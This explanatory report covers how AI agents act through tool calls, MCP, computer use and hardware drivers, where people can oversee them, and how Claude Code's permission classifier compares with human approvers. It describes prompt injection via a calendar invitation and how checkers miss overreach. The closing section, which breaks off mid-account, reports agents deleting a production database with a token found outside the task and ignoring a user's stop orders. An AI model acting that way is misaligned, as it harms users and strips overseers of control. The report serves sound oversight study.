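# How AI agents carry out their plans through software tools and machines, and how much human oversight remains

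## How an AI plan becomes an action, and where people can step in

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools that its developers or users have given it. Most recent agents are built on large language models, which are programs that produce text. That text changes something outside the conversation only when other software treats it as an instruction and carries it out, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or opening a valve. AI systems that don't produce text can also act through other software. On a social platform, for instance, a classifier gives a post a score, and a removal system takes the post down if the score is high enough.

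A chatbot without tools can only list steps. Its user must then "become its hands", as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* puts it, by opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. This is slow, but a person carries out every step and might notice a mistake. Giving the chatbot tools saves the user this work but also removes the automatic check. How much human checking remains depends on what the surrounding software requires people to do and what they can see at that point.

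Engineers call that surrounding software the harness. It is an ordinary program that passes on the model's requests, enforces permissions and returns the results. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the work as four parts of one system. They point to coding agents whose results improved when researchers redesigned the commands for searching and editing files without changing the model. A reliability figure therefore applies to a particular combination of parts and may no longer hold if the harness changes.

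### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer messages an online shop to say she ordered the same kettle twice by mistake and wants one order cancelled and refunded. The harness sends her message to the model, along with the shop's instructions and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies the arguments it accepts. The model never receives the code behind the tools.

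The model drafts a plan: look up the customer's orders, confirm that two of them match, find one that has not shipped, cancel it, refund its price and write back. So far nothing has happened. The model then requests the lookup, and the result shows two orders for the same kettle, A-1041, which has shipped, and A-1042, which has not. It requests the cancellation of A-1042. When the order system confirms this, the model produces the following:

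```json
{
  "id": "call_03",
  "name": "refund_payment",
  "input": {
    "order_id": "A-1042",
    "amount": 39.00,
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

This is a tool call, a structured request that other software then executes. The three fields follow the format in *Handle tool calls* by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The identifier matches each result to its request. *How tool use works*, also by Anthropic, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

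The harness now checks whether the tool exists, whether the arguments fit the schema, whether this agent may issue refunds to this customer, and whether €39 is below the amount at which an employee must agree. If the call passes, the harness forwards it to the payment system, which runs its own checks, such as whether €39 remains to refund on that order. Zhu and Cai want designers to keep the model's proposal, the harness's policy decision and the service's final authorisation separate, so that a mistake in one does not determine the others. The payment system then moves the money and returns a result, the harness adds the result to the conversation, and the model takes the next step. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

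This loop doesn't require a person, so a human check exists only if someone builds one. The ready-made version in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* executes tools as soon as the model calls them, and Anthropic directs developers who want human approval to write their own loop.

If the warehouse dispatches the second kettle before the cancellation arrives, the order system returns an error, and the model can offer a return instead. Other failures produce no error. If the model had confused the two order numbers in its refund request, the schema check would still have passed, because A-1041 is a real order with €39 to refund. Retrying a request can also cause problems. If the payment system pays but its confirmation gets lost, it may pay twice when the model tries again. A refund is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no additional effect, only if its designers have made it so.

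### How models connect to software and machines

The refund used the simplest connection, a function call. The shop's developers wrote both its description and its code. According to Anthropic, calls of this kind make up the vast majority of its tool traffic. They are also the easiest to supervise, because a program can check a named operation with typed arguments, and a person can read it. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers. The model may search several times before the developer's application receives anything, so the developer usually learns of the searches afterwards.

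If developers wrote each connection by hand, linking three AI applications to ten services would take thirty connections. Shared connector standards reduce this work. The most prominent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A service publishes an MCP server, a program that lists its tools in a standard form, and any compatible application can read the list and call the tools. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the standard to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that no single vendor would govern it. The foundation had 305 member organisations on 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

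The latest version of MCP, released on 28 July 2026, makes each request self-contained, so any copy of a server can answer it. That day, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million, and counted over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the totals show that developers have adopted the standard but are a poor guide to how many people use it or how many actions agents take.

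MCP leaves the human role largely to the application. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification says that a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which in technical standards is a recommendation that implementers can set aside with good reason. Servers, by contrast, must validate inputs and implement access controls. The July version made one form of approval easier to build. A server can now respond to a call with a question, such as "Delete 3 files?", an example the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers gave with the release candidate. The application collects the answer and repeats the call with it attached.

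Human oversight is weaker when an agent first gets permission to use a service. In a roadmap dated 16 November 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that the standard's authorisation scheme is designed for a person giving consent in a browser. Increasingly, the request comes from a program in a data centre, working for a user who is absent, and existing servers work around this with pasted keys and long-lived credentials.

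Many applications have no interface for other software. Agents can operate these through computer use, in which the model receives a screenshot and responds with mouse and keyboard commands. In one example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model responds with a left click 512 pixels across the screen and 742 down. The harness performs the click and sends the model a new screenshot. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* announced the tool's general availability, along with a browser tool that reads the structure of a web page and can pick out a particular field or button. Anthropic quotes a customer that runs agents inside healthcare and insurance systems and reports that its longest claims workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13.

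This reach makes the model's actions harder to understand. A reviewer who reads "refund_payment, €39" knows what is about to happen, but needs the screenshot to interpret a pair of coordinates. The newer tool also lets the model request several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Anthropic advises developers to place any human confirmation before each action, because a single turn can complete a whole multistep operation. The company also warns that the model sometimes assumes a click worked without checking, and that instructions hidden in a web page can override the user's own, a problem security researchers call prompt injection.

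Physical equipment adds another layer. Actuators, such as valves, pumps, motors and brakes, turn commands into physical change. Models seldom drive them directly. More often, a conventional control system receives a target, such as a temperature, and makes the rapid adjustments. The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic opened to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026, puts a common driver between the agent and each instrument. The driver accepts simple commands to read or set a value, and gives the agent a description of the device and the safety limits the driver will enforce. The standard also works with other companies' models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

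An agent can also bundle these commands into a script. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the beam through a camera, and then wrote a program that aligned the laser with a single command. A supervisor can inspect such a script before it runs, but approving it means approving every movement in it. Human expertise is still necessary. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to steer Claude towards recognising that foam in the protein samples, not a software bug, was causing errors.

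### Where a person can stand

People can step in at six points. They can set the goal, approve the plan, or approve each action. When approval is required before action, often called "human in the loop", nothing executes until a person agrees. People can also monitor the system as it acts unaided and stop it if needed, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". In escalation, the system hands a decision to a person because of doubt or a fixed rule. After execution, people can review what was done, including through audits, samples, appeals and inspection of the finished work.

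| Position | What the person sees | What the person tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The request and its limits, such as a spending cap | How the agent interprets anything ambiguous |
| Approving the plan | The order and purpose of the steps | A wrong detail in a later call, such as the order number |
| Approving each action | The exact call, before it runs | The combined effect of many calls, and the one bad call among hundreds |
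| Monitoring | Actions and results as they happen | Anything faster than human reaction, and rare faults in long quiet periods |
| Answering escalations | The cases that the agent or a rule has picked out | Errors that raised no doubt |
| Later review | The outcome, and often a full log | The chance to prevent harm, and any case outside the sample |

The two forms of approval have opposite problems, too little detail and too many requests. An employee who approves the kettle plan agrees to "cancel the duplicate order", but the order number appears only later, inside a tool call. Showing her every call would reveal the number but give her many more requests to review. Zhu and Cai describe people who grow used to prompts, misjudge the risk behind them, or approve whatever the agent proposes confidently. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code have shown permission prompts of this kind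 to large numbers of programmers. A high approval rate (the share of requests that people approve) could mean either that the agent proposes sensible actions or that users have stopped reading the prompts.

Escalation lets people review only the difficult cases, but the system must first identify them. If the model does this, it will not escalate mistakes it fails to notice. An agent that has confused two order numbers, for example, has no reason to ask about them. A fixed rule, such as sending every refund above €50 to an employee, is cruder but does not rely on the model's judgement. A shop can use both methods, and might also check a weekly sample of small refunds for errors that both missed.

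When people can step in and what they can do matter as much as what they can see. Zhu and Cai observe that if an agent asks a person only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has had no control. They want anyone overseeing an agent to be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change the plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. They also propose judging oversight by how many errors people detect, how well and how fast they intervene, how heavy their mental load is and whether recovery succeeds, none of which can be inferred from the presence of an approval button.

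### Scales of automation

Long before language models, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, set out ten levels of automation for remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the version that later researchers use most often, the computer offers no help at level one and suggests a single course of action at level four. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level seven up it acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ in whether it tells them afterwards. At level ten it ignores the person. The difference between levels five and six matters when nobody responds. If an AI agent proposes a refund while the employee who reviews refunds is at lunch, the refund waits at level five but goes through at level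 six once the time for a veto runs out.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives separate levels of automation to four functions, rather than one number to the whole system: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The shop's agent could look up and compare orders without supervision but still need an employee to approve the refund.

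In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role. An *operator* runs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives preferences and expert advice when asked, while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs credentials or is about to take a consequential step. The agent decides everything else alone, so this role is near the top of the scale and gives a person much less say than approving every action would. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

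Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each step, or let a simple one process calculations in the background all day. More capable models therefore need not receive less supervision. However, the user's role alone reveals little about safety. They note that an agent that needs only one simple approval for an activity such as earning money carries risks similar to those of an agent that needs none. The open problems they list for the approver's role include "meaningless rubber stamping" and the possibility that an agent with its own aims might exploit a user's inattention.

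Zhu and Cai object to ladders of autonomy in general because a single ranking mixes up how much authority an agent holds, how long its task and permissions last, and how directly it touches live systems or physical equipment. An agent that asks for approval once a day could be editing a test copy of a database or the real one. The user's role is worth knowing, but it has to be reported along with what the agent can access.

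### Length and reversibility

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds dependable. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 50 steps:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60% of 50-step tasks without error, and 37% of 100-step tasks. To finish 95% of 50-step tasks without error, it would need to get about 99.9% of individual steps right, a tenfold cut in its error rate. The same arithmetic applies to repeating a whole task. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test built on retail and airline customer service, in which agents succeeded consistently across repeated attempts much less often than they succeeded once.

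Real agents depart from the formula, most obviously because they repair some of their mistakes. Each turn of the loop returns a result, such as an error message or an unexpected screenshot, that can reveal a mistake to the model. If an agent notices and repairs four in five of its errors before they do damage, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and a 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. If it repairs half of them, the task succeeds 78% of the time. The same calculation applies to a human reviewer or an automated check, whose catch rate is the share of harmful or mistaken actions that it stops. Kwa and colleagues, whose work Zhu and Cai discuss, report rapid growth in the length of the tasks that AI systems complete half the time, and attribute part of this growth to better adaptation to mistakes.

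The repair rate varies with the kind of error, though, so no single correction to the formula works for every error. A failed software test is easy to notice, but a refund on the wrong order produces the same confirmation as a correct one.

Errors are also not independent. An agent that misunderstands a request at the start will get many later steps wrong for the same reason. If the average success rate is still 99% per step, this clustering means that more than 60% of tasks have no errors, while the rest have many more than they would if errors were independent. An early mistake can also leave files or accounts in an inconsistent state, which raises the error rate as the task goes on. The 60% figure illustrates how small risks accumulate, but it would be a poor forecast for any particular agent.

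How much harm an error does depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. An action is reversible if people can undo its effects with acceptable effort and expense after they find a mistake. The shop can reinstate a cancelled order while it still has kettles in stock. To recover a mistaken refund, it has to charge the customer again, and it cannot unsend the email that told her about the refund. Some actions are reversible only for a limited time. For example, a deleted file can be recovered only until its backup expires. In a laboratory, samples spill and parts wear out, and people often cannot restore them to their earlier state. Later review can be enough for actions that are still reversible when the review takes place, but other actions have to be checked before execution.

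A server can use MCP's basic labels to mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or reaching outside systems. An application can then skip confirmation for a lookup and require it for a deletion. An unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive by default. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers acknowledged that many servers carry no labels, that applications differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and that a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For a firm guarantee, they recommend controls that do not depend on labels, such as network restrictions or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent can access).

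Labels on individual tools also do not show the dangers of combining them. The maintainers borrow an example from the programmer Simon Willison, who warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send messages out. An attacker can plant instructions in a calendar invitation, and the agent may read them, open the user's private files and send the contents to the attacker. An application that automatically allows read-only calls would not ask the user before the first two steps, and the third cannot be undone.

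## Coding agents: from asking permission to an automated check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a programmer's terminal or code editor, where it reads and edits files and runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A shell command can do nearly anything its user can do, from running a test to wiping a disk. To limit this risk, Claude Code originally required the user's consent for every file edit and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. During 2026 Anthropic replaced that default with a permission classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a person. Anthropic has published figures on both defaults, and outside researchers have since tested the new one.

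### What users did with the prompts

Users approved almost all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

Anthropic sees the gap as a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. But attentive users can also have high approval rates. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, someone who refuses only that one approves 99.9%. Users can also turn down a plan because they prefer a different method. The option for doing so reads "No, keep planning", according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, so some of the 39% were probably users refining a plan they mostly liked.

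Users' settings are better evidence, and they show that many people had removed the human check before Anthropic did. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing everything, because a rule that lets any Python program run also allows whatever that program does. In addition, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

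Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.)

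Perhaps experienced users have simply stopped paying attention to individual actions. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that they have moved from approval to monitoring.

The interruptions support this only in part. Users who get approval prompts can object by declining one, but without prompts, interrupting is the only way to object while Claude is working, so interruptions could rise even if users object less often overall. Turns without prompts may also contain more actions, so interrupting 9% of turns could mean fewer interruptions per action. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that everyone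 started with approval prompts because of the product's settings.

Interviews offer less evidence that developers actively monitor agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of various coding agents in July and August 2025. These developers rarely watched an agent at work, and those who did mostly skimmed its log. They tended to assign small tasks, so they lost little by waiting for the result. Longer tasks are harder to watch. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

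### How the permission classifier works

Anthropic calls the new arrangement auto mode. It sorts Claude's actions into three tiers:

- **Safe tools and narrow permissions.** Claude can read and search files without review, and can run specific commands that the user has already allowed. Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as the rule admitting any Python program, while auto mode is on.
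- **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run without review, because programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can inspect or undo a change.
- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project go to the classifier.

The classifier checks an action in up to two stages. The first is fast and uses little computation: the classifier gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If an action is flagged, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides, which clears most of the false alarms.

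Anthropic deliberately limits the information the classifier receives. In the original design, it got the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's arguments for an unjustified deletion therefore can't influence the classifier, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach it. The limit also removes useful context. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and Claude asks to cancel job abc123. The classifier has no information showing whether Claude looked up that number or made it up. It should block the request, because the job might belong to a colleague. Anthropic has since added some context, including the user's standing instructions for the project and a check for unsaved work before any command that would discard it.

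Much of the classifier's task is to decide what the user has authorised. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit Claude to delete a whole batch of them. Anthropic says that to clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, that detail is the branch. The classifier also enforces limits that users set in conversation, such as "don't push". These limits can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a written rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

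When the classifier blocks an action, the harness gives Claude the reason, and Claude usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Users can't change these limits. The prompts work only if someone is there to answer them. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached either limit. The current version still blocks the action but lets Claude continue with the rest of the work.

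Auto mode also reduces how often Claude stops to ask the user questions. In the February study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working instead, unless the user's instructions call for such questions.

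On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual mode is still the default for sessions started by another program and for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for health data. Anthropic's own staff had already switched to auto mode, and one of them, Cat Wu, told the programmer Simon Willison that "almost every single person uses auto mode".

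### Comparing the classifier with people

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. In a separate set of 52 real cases where Claude had tried something more drastic than the user had asked for, the classifier missed 17%. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of these cases, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. By adding the second stage, Anthropic accepted about two and a half times as many misses to remove 95% of the false alarms.

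The 17% is a rough figure, since it represents about nine of 52 cases and the statistical uncertainty runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program) as permission for a force push. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

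Later in 2026, Anthropic tested how carefully people review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if approved. Anthropic then tested the classifier on the same commands.

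The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

Requiring both the classifier's and the tester's approval for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rate.

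The result probably overstates how badly programmers would do on their own work. The testers knew little about the system and had nothing to lose by approving a command. An engineer whose own database was at risk might read more closely. The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than real overreach, which usually has some connection to the task. The classifier compares each action with the user's request, and the planted commands were unrelated to that request. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it reported no false-positive rate for the classifier in these sessions.

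The decline over a session is also uncertain evidence of fatigue. Each tester saw only one planted prompt, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have reached high prompt counts more often, which would explain part of the decline. Still, people could do several times better than 13.6% on their own code and catch less than the classifier's 89%.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

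This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People may have kept manual approval because they were working on riskier systems. They could equally have trusted auto mode with their more ambitious tasks, which would bias the comparison the other way. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Ten harmful sessions are 6.3% of 159 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 417. If auto mode sessions triggered more false alarms, the two modes could have produced the same number of serious incidents and still shown this gap.

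The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's tests to a hypothetical set of 10,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous. It assumes that the classifier's false-positive rate of 0.4% also holds for this set.

| Check | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands run | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, overall (13.6%) | 1.4 | 8.6 | Unknown |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts (5%) | 0.5 | 9.5 | Unknown |
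| Classifier on planted commands (89%) | 8.9 | 1.1 | About 40 |
| Classifier on real overreach (83%) | 8.3 | 1.7 | About 40 |

Even at its better figure, the classifier would let about one of the ten dangerous commands run. If its errors are independent, the chance that it stops all ten is only 31%. Most of its blocks would also be mistakes, about 40 out of 49, because harmless commands are so much more common. A mistaken block does little harm if Claude finds another way to do the job. Users who rejected 3% of these commands, as Claude Code's users do, would reject 300 of them, which could include all ten dangerous commands or none.

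### Unclear instructions and other companies' checkers

Anthropic's tests used commands that someone had already recognised as dangerous, but other mistakes depend on facts the user never mentioned. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The classifier let through most of the actions that went beyond the user's authority.

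Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same kind of task to compare the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. They gave each agent 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or clear out old files and branches. In one request, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not mention being allowed to delete only their own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved it.

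| Checker | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often each of the three checkers blocked forbidden actions and how often it blocked permitted ones. The verdicts were also unstable. Over three rounds with the same 24 forbidden actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, then 10, then 16.

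These rates do not contradict the 17% that Anthropic reported, because the tasks were designed to be unclear. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No checker could apply such a rule reliably, and a stranger answering the permission prompts would have had the same difficulty. The programmer who wrote the request would often know whose files were whose and could apply that knowledge by reading the prompts carefully. An automated check lacks that knowledge unless the user writes it down.

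When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of the same 132 actions, down from between 67% and 92%. They also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so ordinary users would not write such complete ones.

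In these tests, clear limits set by a person at the start helped more than a stronger checking model did. Stronger models did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code the misses fell to one in 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict whenever an action reached the second stage, and the harness treats a refusal as a block.

Unlike Claude Code's checker, Codex's Auto-review reads shortened versions of the tool results and can look things up itself before deciding. This extra information did not help it enforce unstated rules. It approved the largest share of forbidden actions, but it also interfered with permitted work least often.

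Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the underlying models. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier could make little difference. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

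### Where programmers still approve by hand

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves, instead of using auto mode, for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). Its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

Some customers already divide their work this way. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic describes three companies that it chose. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production systems. At Nuro, which develops driverless technology, an engineer uses auto mode for all his own code but reads every comment Claude drafts on a colleague's work before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three keep human approval for actions that are hard to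 undo or that affect someone else.

Vorwerck also reports that Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 calls, all harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

The advice to review high-stakes changes in person is reasonable but untested. In one experiment, testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, and even early in a session they caught only about one in six. But the experiment did not cover engineers who turn on manual approval for a short piece of production work. These engineers see few prompts, know the system and will have to deal with the consequences. They can also follow the advice without giving up the automated check, by keeping auto mode on and writing rules that force a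 prompt for particular commands.

### Reviewing the finished code

Auto mode relies on people to catch some mistakes later. It lets Claude edit project files freely because a programmer can inspect the changes afterwards. By default, the classifier also stops Claude from merging a pull request that no person has approved, and in many companies a colleague reviews each pull request before it becomes part of the product. However, auto mode by default also lets Claude bypass this review by sending changes straight to a project's main branch, unless the project's settings prevent it.

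Reviewers now have far more code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

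The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at around half. These silent approvals, like the 97% approval rate for commands, don't show how carefully people read what they approved.

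Because the total was growing, these percentages understate the increase in unreviewed code. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the 89% still held in early 2025, the number without any human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, much less than the total.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if reviewers were letting through more bad code. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and the measure misses undiscovered security flaws, outages, and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company was also strongly committed to AI and did not cap its tool budgets, so other companies may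 have seen smaller changes.

Data from elsewhere show a similar but milder trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this rate hardly changed after early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments. By June 2026, they wrote 36% as many per thousand lines on AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other code, so whatever is reducing their attention affects human-written code too.

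Developers also use AI when they review code themselves. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments under human supervision, and between 13% and 23% let it comment autonomously. An AI system may therefore have done much of the work in a review recorded as human.

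In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, participants discussed reviewing the agent's output more than any other kind of oversight, and they found it difficult. They understood code less well when they had not written it, and they felt obliged to reread everything whenever the agent fixed something, in case the fix had changed other parts. How closely they read depended on the stakes. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

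Most of the developers relied on shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others accepted code that passed its tests, which is only as safe as the tests, and agents sometimes write those too. Many skimmed the changes for anything that looked out of place. When developers didn't know a programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent, even though they were then least able to notice an error. One participant had released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He said that he had reviewed every line and that "they looked legit".

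Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place before agents routinely handled tasks lasting hours, so the study can't show how common each shortcut is now. It does describe much oversight that approval rates don't measure. Before an agent started, these developers listed commands it must never run, divided large tasks into pieces small enough to check, and argued with it about the plan. They put effort into planning partly to avoid reviewing and repairing the code later.

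## Agents that deleted data or acted without permission

Programmers can usually reverse a bad code change, but agents also work with live databases, mailboxes and public websites, where a mistake affects customers or strangers immediately and may be hard to undo. Published accounts of three failures in 2026 give enough detail to follow what happened. In February, an email agent kept deleting messages while its user told it to stop. In April, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In July, a model under test sent the police a false tip about a murder, and its developer took more than two months to notice.

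### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the storage volume that held PocketOS's production database. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records, and it keeps its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

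According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. To do this it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single request with the token attached. The volume was gone within nine seconds, and as far as Crane could tell, its backups were gone too.

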